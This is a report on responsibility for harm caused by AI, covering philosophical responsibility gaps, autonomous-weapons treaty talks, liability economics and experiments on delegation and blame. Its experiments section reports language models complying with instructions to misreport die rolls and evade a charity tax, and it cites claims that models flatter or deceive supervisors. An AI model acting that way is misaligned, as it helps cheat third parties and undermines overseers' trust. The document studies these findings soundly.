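The strongest replies concede that somebody is often at fault but argue that a gap remains. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher observes that people who are wronged look for a culprit who deserves to be punished. As robots cause more of the harm people suffer, he expects this search to fail more often, because robots are not fit targets for punishment and the humans behind them may not have done anything that deserves it. He warns that the public may then turn on scapegoats or lose faith in the law. He also sees an opportunity for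 those who think criminal justice already relies too much on retribution.

Danaher's retribution gap survives most of the objections. A human pilot who bombed the prisoners on purpose would be a murderer, but Sparrow's officer is not, even if she was reckless. When a machine replaces the pilot, the prisoners still die but there is no murderer to punish. Whether that is a moral loss or only a disappointment depends on one's view of retribution. Someone who values punishment mainly because it prevents crime will not mind having no murderer to punish if recklessness rules and better testing prevent as many bombings.

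In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four problems that they think the debate has treated as one. A benefits office whose software wrongly stops a disabled woman's payments can illustrate all four. There is a *culpability gap* if nobody is enough at fault to be blamed. There is a *moral accountability gap* if the caseworker who signed the letter cannot explain the decision, even to himself, and a *public accountability gap* if no official can explain it to a court or parliament. There is an *active responsibility gap* if the designers and managers never saw it as their job to prevent such errors. This gap exists before anyone is harmed.

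Matthias had only the culpability gap in mind. The other gaps arise from secrecy and bad organisation as well as from machine learning, and they can exist even when somebody could have been responsible. They are also easier to fix. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to build systems that respond to the relevant human reasons, with at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it.

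The word "gap" can also refer to a mere shortage of evidence about who was responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who was responsible when it fails. Four companies had some part in the PocketOS deletion. An outsider might be unable to apportion fault among them even if some or all of them were at fault.

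### Moral crumple zones

The opposite error is to blame a person who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this error in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame in the same way, which protects the technology and the company behind it. A frequently cited example is Uber's safety driver, who was convicted after prosecutors had cleared the company.

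One of Elish's main cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and the crew did not recover it. This was pilot error in one sense, but years of reliable automation had given pilots little practice flying by hand at that altitude, and the system returned control to them at night, in bad weather, with confusing instruments.

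The pilots did make mistakes and deserve some blame, but the crumple zone puts too much of it on them. Excusing every operator is therefore not the remedy. It is more useful to ask whether the operator had the time and information to notice the problem and whether she could have stopped it. A soldier who must approve 300 targets in an hour has twelve seconds for each. She is recorded as having approved every strike, but she can hardly check any of the targets, so most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set that pace.

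One proposed cure for the responsibility gap is a rule that some person must always answer for the machine. This rule closes the gap formally, but if that person has no real power over the machine, it creates the crumple zone Elish describes, which is the injustice to officers that Sparrow predicted.

### What states have agreed about autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. In 2019 its members adopted eleven guiding principles, ten of them from 2018 and a new one on human-machine interaction (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2019). According to one principle, humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and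 they should consider this throughout a weapon's life, starting with its design.

The principle does not fully answer Sparrow, who already accepts as a premise that machines cannot be accountable. It keeps responsibility with people without explaining how holding them responsible can be fair. It is also not binding. Article 36 (2019), a group that campaigns on weapons law, reports that France and Germany later presented the principles as a political declaration.

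The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a later draft by the treaty's expert group dated 18 December, comes closer to an answer. It records wording the group had provisionally agreed on. This wording makes states and individuals responsible "for their decisions" about these weapons, which fits the view that deploying one is itself an act for which someone is responsible. It would prohibit using a weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. States should also ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the operation.

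Those two rules address Matthias's argument directly, since they keep unpredictable learning machines off the battlefield and make anyone who sends one there at fault. The draft would also restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Its call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" leaves much room for interpretation. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that such control would erode, because combat was becoming too fast for human approval and enemies would jam the link between a weapon and its operator.

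Existing war crimes law does not close the gap by itself. The founding treaty of the International Criminal Court makes a commander guilty of crimes by forces under her control if she knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable steps. That rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, which a robot cannot do. A prosecutor would have to charge the commander for her own conduct, and the court normally requires intent and knowledge. The state would be answerable for the attack as its own act, though it cannot be imprisoned.

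EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) examines the definition of these systems in a report that the experts adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. The definition covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. The looser wording could cover a network in which one sensor finds a target, another system confirms it and a third fires, with the combination changing from one attack to the next. Before an attack, nobody may be able to say which components belong to the weapon, which would also make it hard to say which officers and engineers are responsible for it.

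Most governments want a treaty on AI weapons. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee to move to negotiations (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Nine abstained, and only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. It works by consensus, so any of the 128 member states can block a decision. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that around 100 countries backed legally binding rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the United States instead proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and that Russia objected to the agenda on the opening day.

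At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the last night of the talks, delegates were considering a text under which they would "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions had been removed (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The final decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, and the experts are to report back in 2028.

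The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant achievement, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots said the delay put civilians at risk. Some observers and former military officials told Farge that states should be prepared to consider a separate process outside the convention. That would remove the veto, but the countries that used it, which include some of the largest arms producers, would probably not sign.

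## The economic case for making principals pay

Economists judge a liability rule mainly by how it changes what people do before an accident. Someone who expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, and a good rule leads that person to take the precautions worth their cost and skip the rest. This argument for making principals pay does not depend on whether they deserve blame, and it is separate from the fairness arguments judges tend to give.

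### When a precaution pays for itself

Suppose a property company has trees felled every year beside occupied houses. An accident would do $1,000,000 of damage, and the chance of one is 3 per cent a year. Using a winch would cost $10,000 a year and reduce the chance to 1 per cent. The winch is worth using if its cost, *c*, is less than the fall in the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm, *H*:

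*c* < (fall in probability) × *H*

Two per cent of $1,000,000 is $20,000, so the winch is worth twice its price.

But whoever decides about the winch will be thinking of their own money, and nobody can lose more than they have. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000, who will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. A party with assets *A* therefore takes the precaution only if:

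*c* < (fall in probability) × (the smaller of *H* and *A*)

| Who would have to pay | Assets | Expected damages the winch saves them | Worth $10,000 to them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property company | over $1,000,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Self-employed tree surgeon | $200,000 | $4,000 | No |
| Forestry robot | none | $0 | No |

The winch would pay for itself only if the tree surgeon had more than $500,000. If the company is liable for his accidents, it has a reason to buy the winch or insist that he use one.

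Dari Mattiacci (2003) points out that how much care a party with few assets takes also depends on whether the precaution makes accidents rarer or less damaging. A device that halved the damage without making accidents rarer would save the tree surgeon nothing, because an accident costing $500,000 would ruin him just as one costing $1,000,000 would.

### Why a machine is the extreme case

The tree surgeon has some reason to be careful. He could lose his savings, and the tree could fall on him. A robot has no savings and no fear of injury, so making it alone liable would not lead to even the cheapest precaution. (Whether designers can give an AI system incentives of its own is a separate question.)

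Such a rule would also make the robot look cheaper than it is. A solvent felling firm that uses the winch has to charge its customers $10,000 a year for the winch and another $10,000 to cover the remaining 1 per cent chance of an accident. The owner of a robot without a winch would bear neither cost, while the neighbours would face an expected loss of $30,000. The owner could therefore underbid the firm while using the more dangerous method.

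*The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes, 1984) describes the same temptation with human delegates. If only the delegate is liable, he and the principal gain by leaving him unable to pay. Their gain is the unpaid part of the damages multiplied by the chance of an accident. For the tree surgeon without a winch, that is 3 per cent of $800,000, or $24,000 a year, which the two can share by adjusting his fee. The industry also grows too large, because its prices leave out part of the harm it does. Making the principal liable as well removes the gain, provided the two together can pay.

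Lewis Kornhauser argued in 1982 that the choice of defendant has no economic effect if the delegate can pay every judgment in full, because the parties can then divide the cost by contract. Sykes agrees only where such contracts are cheap to make and enforce, and he cites evidence that principals very rarely use their right to recover damages from their agents. The choice always matters when the delegate is a robot, because a robot can't pay a judgment or negotiate a contract.

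Under the model so far, some person or company should pay, but several may qualify. Shavell's test is whether a party has assets at stake and can control the one that does the harm. A related idea is to choose whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply. If a deployer can stop an agent from deleting databases by spending $1,000 on narrower permissions, but the developer would have to spend $50,000 on retraining, the deployer should bear that risk. The developer should bear the risk of flaws that only it can find.

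Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain why this often favours making the provider liable. Users may be unable to recognise a defect in an AI agent or change how the agent works. Providers object that they cannot anticipate what customers will do with an agent and so cannot quantify the risk. Gabison and Xian want the two sides to divide the risk by contract, once legislators and courts have clarified who is initially liable. That works only if the deployer can pay its share, which is a reason to keep the developer liable for the rest.

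### How much of the activity goes ahead

Even with the winch, the neighbours face an expected loss of $10,000 a year. Under strict liability, the company bears that loss as well as the $10,000 cost of the winch, so it has trees felled only if the work is worth more than $20,000. Under negligence, it owes nothing once it has taken reasonable care, so it goes ahead whenever the work is worth more than $10,000. A job worth $15,000 would then proceed, although it costs the company and its neighbours a total of $20,000.

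This difference is the main economic argument for strict liability when care cannot remove the risk, as with the robot that wrecks one house for every 8,000 trees. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is adequate for AI agents of that kind. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that the law should treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity. Desai, in *‘Strict liability’*, finds strict liability attractive because it would move the risk from the public to the companies that hope to profit.

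Strict liability can also stop activities that are worth having. Suppose an AI service brings its maker $15,000 and gives other people $12,000 in benefits that they do not pay for. The service is worthwhile if its total cost is $20,000, but a maker that had to bear the whole cost would withdraw it. Strict liability may also give victims less reason to protect themselves, unless courts reduce damages for victims who were careless.

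Shavell found that negligence has another advantage when the defendant has limited assets. Taking due care ends a party's liability altogether under negligence, but only makes liability less likely under strict liability. For a tree surgeon with $400,000, a $10,000 winch would save 2 per cent of his assets, or $8,000, under strict liability, so he would not buy it. Under negligence it would save the full 3 per cent, or $12,000, so he would. This advantage disappears for a robot, which has no assets to lose.

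### Delegates the principal cannot watch

Making the company liable leads to a winch being used only if the company can get the tree surgeon to use it. Sykes thinks this is simple when the principal can easily observe the work, because the principal can give an order and dismiss anyone who ignores it. A principal who sees only whether an accident happened has to reward or punish the agent based on that result.

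Punishment has little effect on someone who would already lose everything he owns, and a reward would have to be very large. To make the winch worthwhile to a tree surgeon with $200,000, the company would have to promise him a bonus of about $300,000 for every year without an accident, to save itself $20,000 in expected damages. Kornhauser's model allowed for overpaying delegates in this way, but Sykes doubted that it happens often. He thought liability could even make delegates slightly less careful if principals responded by cutting their pay, leaving them with less to lose.

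Sykes still concluded that making principals liable is rarely, if ever, harmful overall, because it at least stops the activity from growing too large. *Beyond master-servant*, a 2005 chapter criticising vicarious liability, makes a stronger claim about the principal's influence. It argues that organisations ultimately determine whether the people working for them take cost-effective precautions.

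Part of this problem is simpler with a machine, because its owner can bolt on a winch and does not have to persuade the machine to use it. Observing a machine may be harder, as Kolt warned, and Gabison and Xian add that language models sometimes flatter or deceive the people who supervise them. A deployer that cannot tell whether its agent is behaving well, and cannot change the model, can still decide how often to use it and what to give it access to. Liability gives the deployer a reason to make those decisions carefully.

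### Compulsory insurance and companies with few assets

Insurance could provide the money that a delegate lacks, but a delegate with few assets has little reason to buy it. Without a winch, the tree surgeon would pay at least $30,000 a year for full insurance, and $24,000 of that would cover losses that otherwise fall on the neighbours.

The state can make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. The effect on safety then depends on whether the insurer can check what precautions its customers take. If it can check whether the tree surgeon has a winch, it will charge him about $10,000 with the winch and $30,000 without it, and he will buy the winch to save $20,000. If it cannot check, he pays the same premium either way and has no financial reason to take care. Shavell warns that compulsory cover could then make accidents more likely than if the tree surgeon's own money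 were at risk. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance altogether, apparently for fear of weakening deterrence.

An insurer can fairly easily check whether a customer using AI agents keeps backups and limits the agents' permissions, but it will find it much harder to assess how well a developer trained the model. Some insurers would rather avoid the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A small deployer whose policy contains such an exclusion can pay claims only from its own assets. A law requiring cover that nobody would sell would amount to a ban on using agents.

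A legislature could instead require anyone running a risky business to own a minimum amount of assets. Shavell considers this a blunt rule. A chemical plant might be able to cause $2 million of damage but have expected losses of only $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude people who could easily afford the expected losses and might run the plant well. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2004) raises the same concern about both requirements. Either could protect large AI developers from smaller competitors.

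A rich firm could also put its agents in a poorly funded subsidiary, as the landowner could with her robot. The subsidiary would then skip precautions, just as a poor tree surgeon does. Making the parent company liable restores the incentive to take precautions, if courts can find the parent and the parent controls the agents.

### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

Some harms would exceed the assets of any company, so even the richest developer could be in the tree surgeon's position. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could spend $500 million on tests that reduce the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in 10,000. The tests are worth $1 billion to society but save the developer only $100 million in expected damages, so liability alone will not persuade it to run them.

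Courts can never collect full damages for an AI catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil therefore proposes making developers pay for the risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. These damages would not require malice or recklessness. Weil would also make developers strictly liable and require them to carry liability insurance.

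Suppose releasing a model creates a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe for which nobody could collect damages. The expected harm is $10 million. Suppose the same weakness in the model also creates a one-in-100 chance of a $50 million accident that would reach court. To make the developer bear the expected $10 million from the catastrophe, the court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages to the $50 million in compensation, because there is only a one-in-100 chance that the accident happens and the court can award them.

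Nobody knows these probabilities, and a jury's guess could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction. The method also assumes that the same precautions would prevent both the small accident and the catastrophe. If the two require different precautions, the developer will spend its money on preventing the accidents that lead to lawsuits.

The US Constitution is a further obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and the award in this example is 20 times. The Court also treats the defendant's blameworthiness as the most important guide to the amount, which makes punitive damages harder to justify against a developer that was not even reckless. Weil's best precedent is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss.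 It did so partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm, but that defendant had acted in bad faith.

Insurance may not pay these awards either, since some states, including California and New York, do not allow insurers to cover punitive damages. Weil continues to press for reform in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), which calls for three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

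### Whether liability can replace regulation

In September 2026, members of the Trump administration's circle argued that liability makes new safety rules unnecessary. AI companies had asked the government to help slow development. In response, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, accused them of warning of a 10 per cent chance of extinction while asking for a "liability shield", according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026). He said the companies could slow down whenever they wanted, and that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

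David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, thought product liability and market pressure already disciplined AI companies, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He opposed an approval process that would replace product liability. The report compares his view with the European Union's choice of strict liability for software, but the EU also regulates AI directly.

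The economic model supports them on the liability shield. A company that knew it would never pay would, like the robot, have no financial reason to buy the winch. Liability also makes use of developers' knowledge of their own systems, which a regulator may lack. Senator Josh Hawley added a political argument at a 2023 Senate hearing. He said that companies usually end up controlling the agencies meant to regulate them, and asked why Congress should not simply let people sue.

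But liability deters only if companies expect courts to impose it. If the property company thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of having to pay after an accident, the winch saves it $8,000 on average instead of $20,000, so it will not spend $10,000 on one. If Weil is right that nobody may be liable for what a rogue agent does, companies may also have less reason to make agents safe. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that there are few precedents on who must pay or how careful developers have to be. The administration could answer that Congress should clarify the law, but that would mean passing new rules after all.

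The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus told Hawley at the 2023 hearing that litigation can take a decade or more. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), he supports liability but denies that it is an argument against regulation, since commercial aviation depends on both. Bessent's own example, extinction, is the hardest for Bessent's position, because afterward there would be no court and nobody to sue. Only a measure that applies beforehand, such as a rule or an inspection, could deter a developer from taking that risk.

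Regulation alone would also allow too much risky activity because, as Shavell notes, a company that only has to follow safety rules does not pay for the harm it still causes. He suggests that a combination of policies would work best because each is imperfect. By this reasoning, Sacks is right to resist an approval process that cancels liability, but not one that leaves liability in place.

The two sides may disagree less than it seems. Sacks told an interviewer that he would accept limited standards for transparency and audits if the auditors were truly independent, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). The White House's October warning against late notification of incidents is effectively a safety rule, though Eastland reports that the Super Intelligence Force did not say what would happen to a company that ignored it.

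## Experiments on delegation, honesty and blame

The economic case for holding principals liable assumes that they weigh the cost of a precaution against the damages they expect to owe. People in experiments also care about how they look to others and to themselves, and delegating a decision can change how they look without changing the outcome. Most of the evidence comes from games in which strangers divide small sums of money.

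### Hiring someone to be selfish

In the *dictator game*, one player decides how much of a sum to share with another, who has no say. Many players share some of it, although they could keep it all. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) had principals play the game repeatedly, either deciding for themselves or hiring agents to decide for them. Across three experiments, recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

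Principals tended to hire the agents who gave least, so no principal had to order anyone to give little. Similarly, a landowner who always hires the cheapest tree surgeon never has to tell one to work without a winch. The usual explanation is that the principal feels less responsible because somebody else made the choice, while the agent feels that he is only carrying out orders.

Agents can be more selfish than their principals. Szymczak (2026) had human agents choose how hard to work and how much money to give to or take from a third party, under a flat-wage contract that nobody could enforce. The principals set targets that respected ethical limits, but on average the agents took money from the third party.

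### Who pays for an unfair choice

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured responsibility by how heavily people punished. Students in Zurich, in groups of four, divided 20 points, each worth about $2.40. One player, the decider, could give everyone five points, or give nine each to himself and a second player and one each to the remaining two. He could also hand the choice to the second player, who would gain just as much from the unfair split. One of the remaining two could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

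The main version had 144 students. In a variant with 132 other students, the decider could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew would produce the unfair split 40 per cent of the time.

| Who chose the unfair split | Points taken from the decider | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The decider | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second player, after delegation | 1.31 | 3.96 |
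| The die, after delegation | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Deciders who delegated to a person avoided more than two-thirds of the punishment, although they could have guaranteed a fair split themselves. Delegating also earned them the most, an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing fairly and 4.73 for choosing unfairly. Only 17 per cent of deciders delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56 per cent when somebody could. In a ten-round version, delegation rose from 53 per cent in the first half to 66 per cent in the second, and the losers did not punish deciders more as the rounds went on.

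Bartling and Fischbacher propose measuring each player's responsibility as their share of the total rise in the probability of the unfair outcome. Given how students chose in the main version, that probability was about 39 per cent before anyone moved. Delegating raised it to 40 per cent, because two in five delegates chose unfairly, and a delegate's unfair choice then raised it to 100. The delegator therefore caused about one of the 61 percentage points, or 2 per cent of the rise, but the losers gave him a quarter of the punishment. Still, across all the versions, the measure predicted punishment better than theories based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions. It also implies that a principal who picks a delegate almost certain to behave badly should get more of the blame.

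Bartling and Fischbacher quote a consultancy that openly rented out temporary executives to make unpopular decisions, so that the permanent leaders could take over "untainted by any residual negative feelings".

Delegating can reduce punishment even when the delegate has no real choice. Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, had 64 people play a game in which one player could split $10 with a poorer player or sell the right to do so to an intermediary. A fourth player could then reduce only the first player's earnings. When the first player kept all $10, the fourth player took away $5.22 on average. When the first player sold the right for $10, the intermediary had nothing left to share and the poorer player again got nothing, but the fourth player took away only $4.30 on average.

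That reduction is much smaller than the one in Zurich, and 28 of the 64 never punished the direct choice more harshly. The reduction nearly vanished when the first player took $7 or less. In a related game, where the first player could let the intermediary take money from the poorer player, Coffman found no reliable difference. But *Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary* reports a similar shift. Punishers took less from selfish deciders who used a go-between and more from the go-between, even though delegating had ruled out a fair outcome. Coffman also found that charitable giving earns less reward when it is indirect.

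### Harm that a company passes on

In 2005, the drug company Merck sold the rights to two slow-selling cancer drugs to a smaller firm. The buyer raised the price, and some patients' monthly costs rose from $160 to $1,100. In *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009) gave 150 people an online questionnaire based on the case. Some read that a company had raised the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill. Others read that it had sold the rights to a smaller firm, which raised the price to $15. On a scale where 10 meant very unethical, readers gave the company 6.85 for raising the price itself and 5.05 for selling the rights, although the sale left patients worse off. A third group saw both versions and thought the sale was worse. Scenarios about toxic land and a polluting power plant produced the same pattern.

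One possible defence of the lenient readers is that a seller may not know what the buyer will do. Paharia and colleagues tested this on 518 people in Kentucky, this time with a final price of $9 in every version. People judged the company most harshly when it raised the price itself, scoring it 7.45, and least harshly for a plain sale, at 5.85. The score was 6.35 if the company knew the buyer's plans, and 6.62 if the other firm was a contractor that had agreed to charge $9. About half of the leniency remained even when the company knew and controlled the final price.

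The effect disappeared when 43 people rated all four versions together. They gave almost the same score to the company that raised the price, the one that knew and the one that used a contractor, and were more lenient only towards the plain sale. People who can compare cases seem to judge by knowledge and control, which are also central to moral philosophy and much of the law. In another experiment, 142 people judged the company more harshly if they had first read that it might have sold the drug to avoid bad publicity.

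### Ways of telling a machine to cheat

A human delegate can refuse a dishonest job. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested what happens when the delegate is a machine. They used the *die-roll task*, in which a participant watches a die roll on a screen, reports the number and earns that many cents. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents. Reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents, so cheating could add at most 25 cents.

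In the first experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program in one of three ways. Some wrote *rules*, stating which number the program should report for each possible roll. Some trained it on *examples*, choosing a set of honest reports, occasionally inflated ones or only sixes. The rest set a *goal* on a seven-position dial, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

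| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| Through a machine, by rules | about 75% |
| Through a machine, by examples | about 50% |
| Through a machine, by a goal | about 15% |

A second experiment let 801 participants choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, whichever method they were offered, and their honesty was much the same as in the first experiment.

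Köbis and colleagues attribute the differences to how explicitly a person has to request the lie. Writing the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" is an explicit request, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can let the machine misreport the roll and deny, even to herself, that she asked for it. The explanation is incomplete, since the researchers had not expected people who wrote rules to be so much less honest than people who reported the rolls themselves.

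The exact percentages depend partly on how cheating was scored. Six of the dial's seven positions counted as cheating, including the one next to full accuracy, so the 85 per cent includes anyone who wanted only slightly more profit. But the main results held when the researchers compared the reported totals and when they relabelled the dial.

### How often delegates obeyed

People now instruct AI systems in ordinary language, as they would an employee. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and an AI delegate. The writers said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that they asked for more cheating from AI delegates than from human ones. When the instructions called for cheating on every roll, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 79 per cent. The 975 human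 delegates often reported honestly instead, although they could earn a bonus for doing what the writer wanted.

In a fourth experiment, participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare it, knowing that 35 per cent of what they declared would go to the Red Cross as a tax. Those who wrote instructions asked AI delegates to declare 82.9 per cent of the income on average and human delegates to declare 85.0 per cent, a small but statistically reliable difference. The models followed about 60 per cent of requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human delegates followed between 25 and 40 per cent of requests for full cheating.

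Obedience matters more here than temptation, as a rough calculation shows. In the die-roll task, 55 of the 390 writers, or about 14 in every 100, asked the machine for full cheating. Human delegates who obeyed 40 per cent of such requests would carry out about six of those 14, while machines that obeyed 95 per cent would carry out about 13. Cheating would more than double without anyone becoming less honest, and it would grow further if cheap machines led people to delegate more often.

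The researchers also added warnings, either in the operator's standing instructions or at the end of the user's message. In the die-roll task, a general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on the three newer models. An explicit ban ("you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances") worked best, as long as it came at the end of the user's message. In the tax task, milder reminders in that position also worked on every model except Llama. A company could add such bans automatically, but it would have to foresee and name each kind of cheating.

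These models came out between June 2023 and December 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a model on sale in late 2026 would behave. Developers may have trained later models to refuse more often. But the newer models tested in the experiment were not clearly better than the older ones, since GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the only one that responded well to every warning in the die-roll task. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts that delegation to AI will increase dishonesty because developers design these systems to please the user, and calls for research on ways to prevent it.

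People can also delegate by choosing among delegates, as Hamman's principals did. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues showed principals the past reports of several delegates. The principals preferred dishonest delegates, whether human or machine, but were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

### When delegation makes people more cooperative

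Delegating to a machine can also improve conduct. In a collective-risk game, group members pay into a common fund over several rounds, and if the fund misses its target, they will probably all lose whatever they kept. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that groups cooperated more and reached the target more often when artificial agents played for them. An earlier paper, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), cites mixed results from other games. In one study, people acted more fairly through programmed agents than in person, but in another, negotiators designed agents that were less fair than people usually are face to face.

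The collective-risk and die-roll results are compatible because the games have different incentives. People who cheated in the die-roll task gained money and lost nothing, whereas players who contribute too little to the common fund in the collective-risk game may lose everything. Choosing a strategy in advance makes players think about the whole game and stops them from withdrawing in anger halfway through. Delegation may therefore help people keep to a plan, whether generous or dishonest.

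Each person's influence over the machine also matters. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, had participants make choices that trained an algorithm. Participants made a larger share of selfish choices when the algorithm learned from many people, so that each person's data mattered less. This is worrying for commercial AI models, which developers train on data from enormous numbers of people.

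### Whether using a machine reduces blame

After Air Berlin collapsed in 2017, Lufthansa's domestic fares rose sharply, and Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that companies can't hide behind algorithms. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested whether people can avoid blame by delegating to a machine.

A 2019 experiment at a German university had 149 participants. Each solved ten logic puzzles, then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine a stranger's bonus. For some the delegate was another participant, and for others it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The strangers could then add up to €4 to the delegator's pay or subtract up to €4 from it. They treated delegators significantly better after a machine's failure than after a person's, but the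 type of delegate made no significant difference when the delegate succeeded. Delegators do not seem to have expected this, since participants did not delegate to the machine significantly more often than to a person.

This appears to contradict the Zurich result, where deciders who used a die were punished more than twice as much as those who used a person. But the settings differed. In Zurich, the decider profited from the unfair split, and the losers could punish the human delegate instead. In the German experiment, the delegator gained nothing from the stranger's loss, the failure was an honest mistake, and the strangers could change only the delegator's pay. The German result therefore suggests that people forgive someone who relies on a machine in good faith. It is weak evidence of how they would judge a company that profits from what its machine does, which is the usual situation in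 a lawsuit.

People who share a decision with a machine seem to feel no less guilty than those who share it with a person. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), in *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, had either two people or a person and a computer decide jointly in a version of the dictator game. The type of partner had no effect on how responsible or guilty people felt. People chose selfishly more often when they shared the decision with a computer than when they decided alone, but sharing the decision seems to have mattered more than the partner being a machine, since they behaved quite similarly with a human partner.

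In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025), evaluators could punish real people who had acted selfishly after receiving advice from an AI system, advice from a person or no advice. Evaluators were somewhat more lenient toward people who had followed selfish advice. They thought people were more responsible for a selfish choice if the advice came from AI rather than a person, but punished them no differently. Someone who takes advice still makes the choice herself, so this result may not apply to an AI agent that acts alone.

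### Blaming the machine itself

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about imagined crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. If only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both did, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers warned that juries might therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation, which would fit Elish's moral crumple zone. The jury in the Key Largo case did blame the driver more than Tesla, but one verdict cannot confirm the theory, especially as that driver was plainly careless.

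Other experiments suggest that a more capable machine attracts more blame. Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart (2021) gave 347 people a story about an AI system that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser. Participants blamed the system if they thought it knew about the risk, and more of them thought so when the story described it as more advanced. They also shifted blame from the user to the system when it was more sophisticated. This supports Andrew Ferguson's complaint that talking about AI agents as people helps to shield companies, since the public may blame the software if a firm advertises it as an independent thinker.

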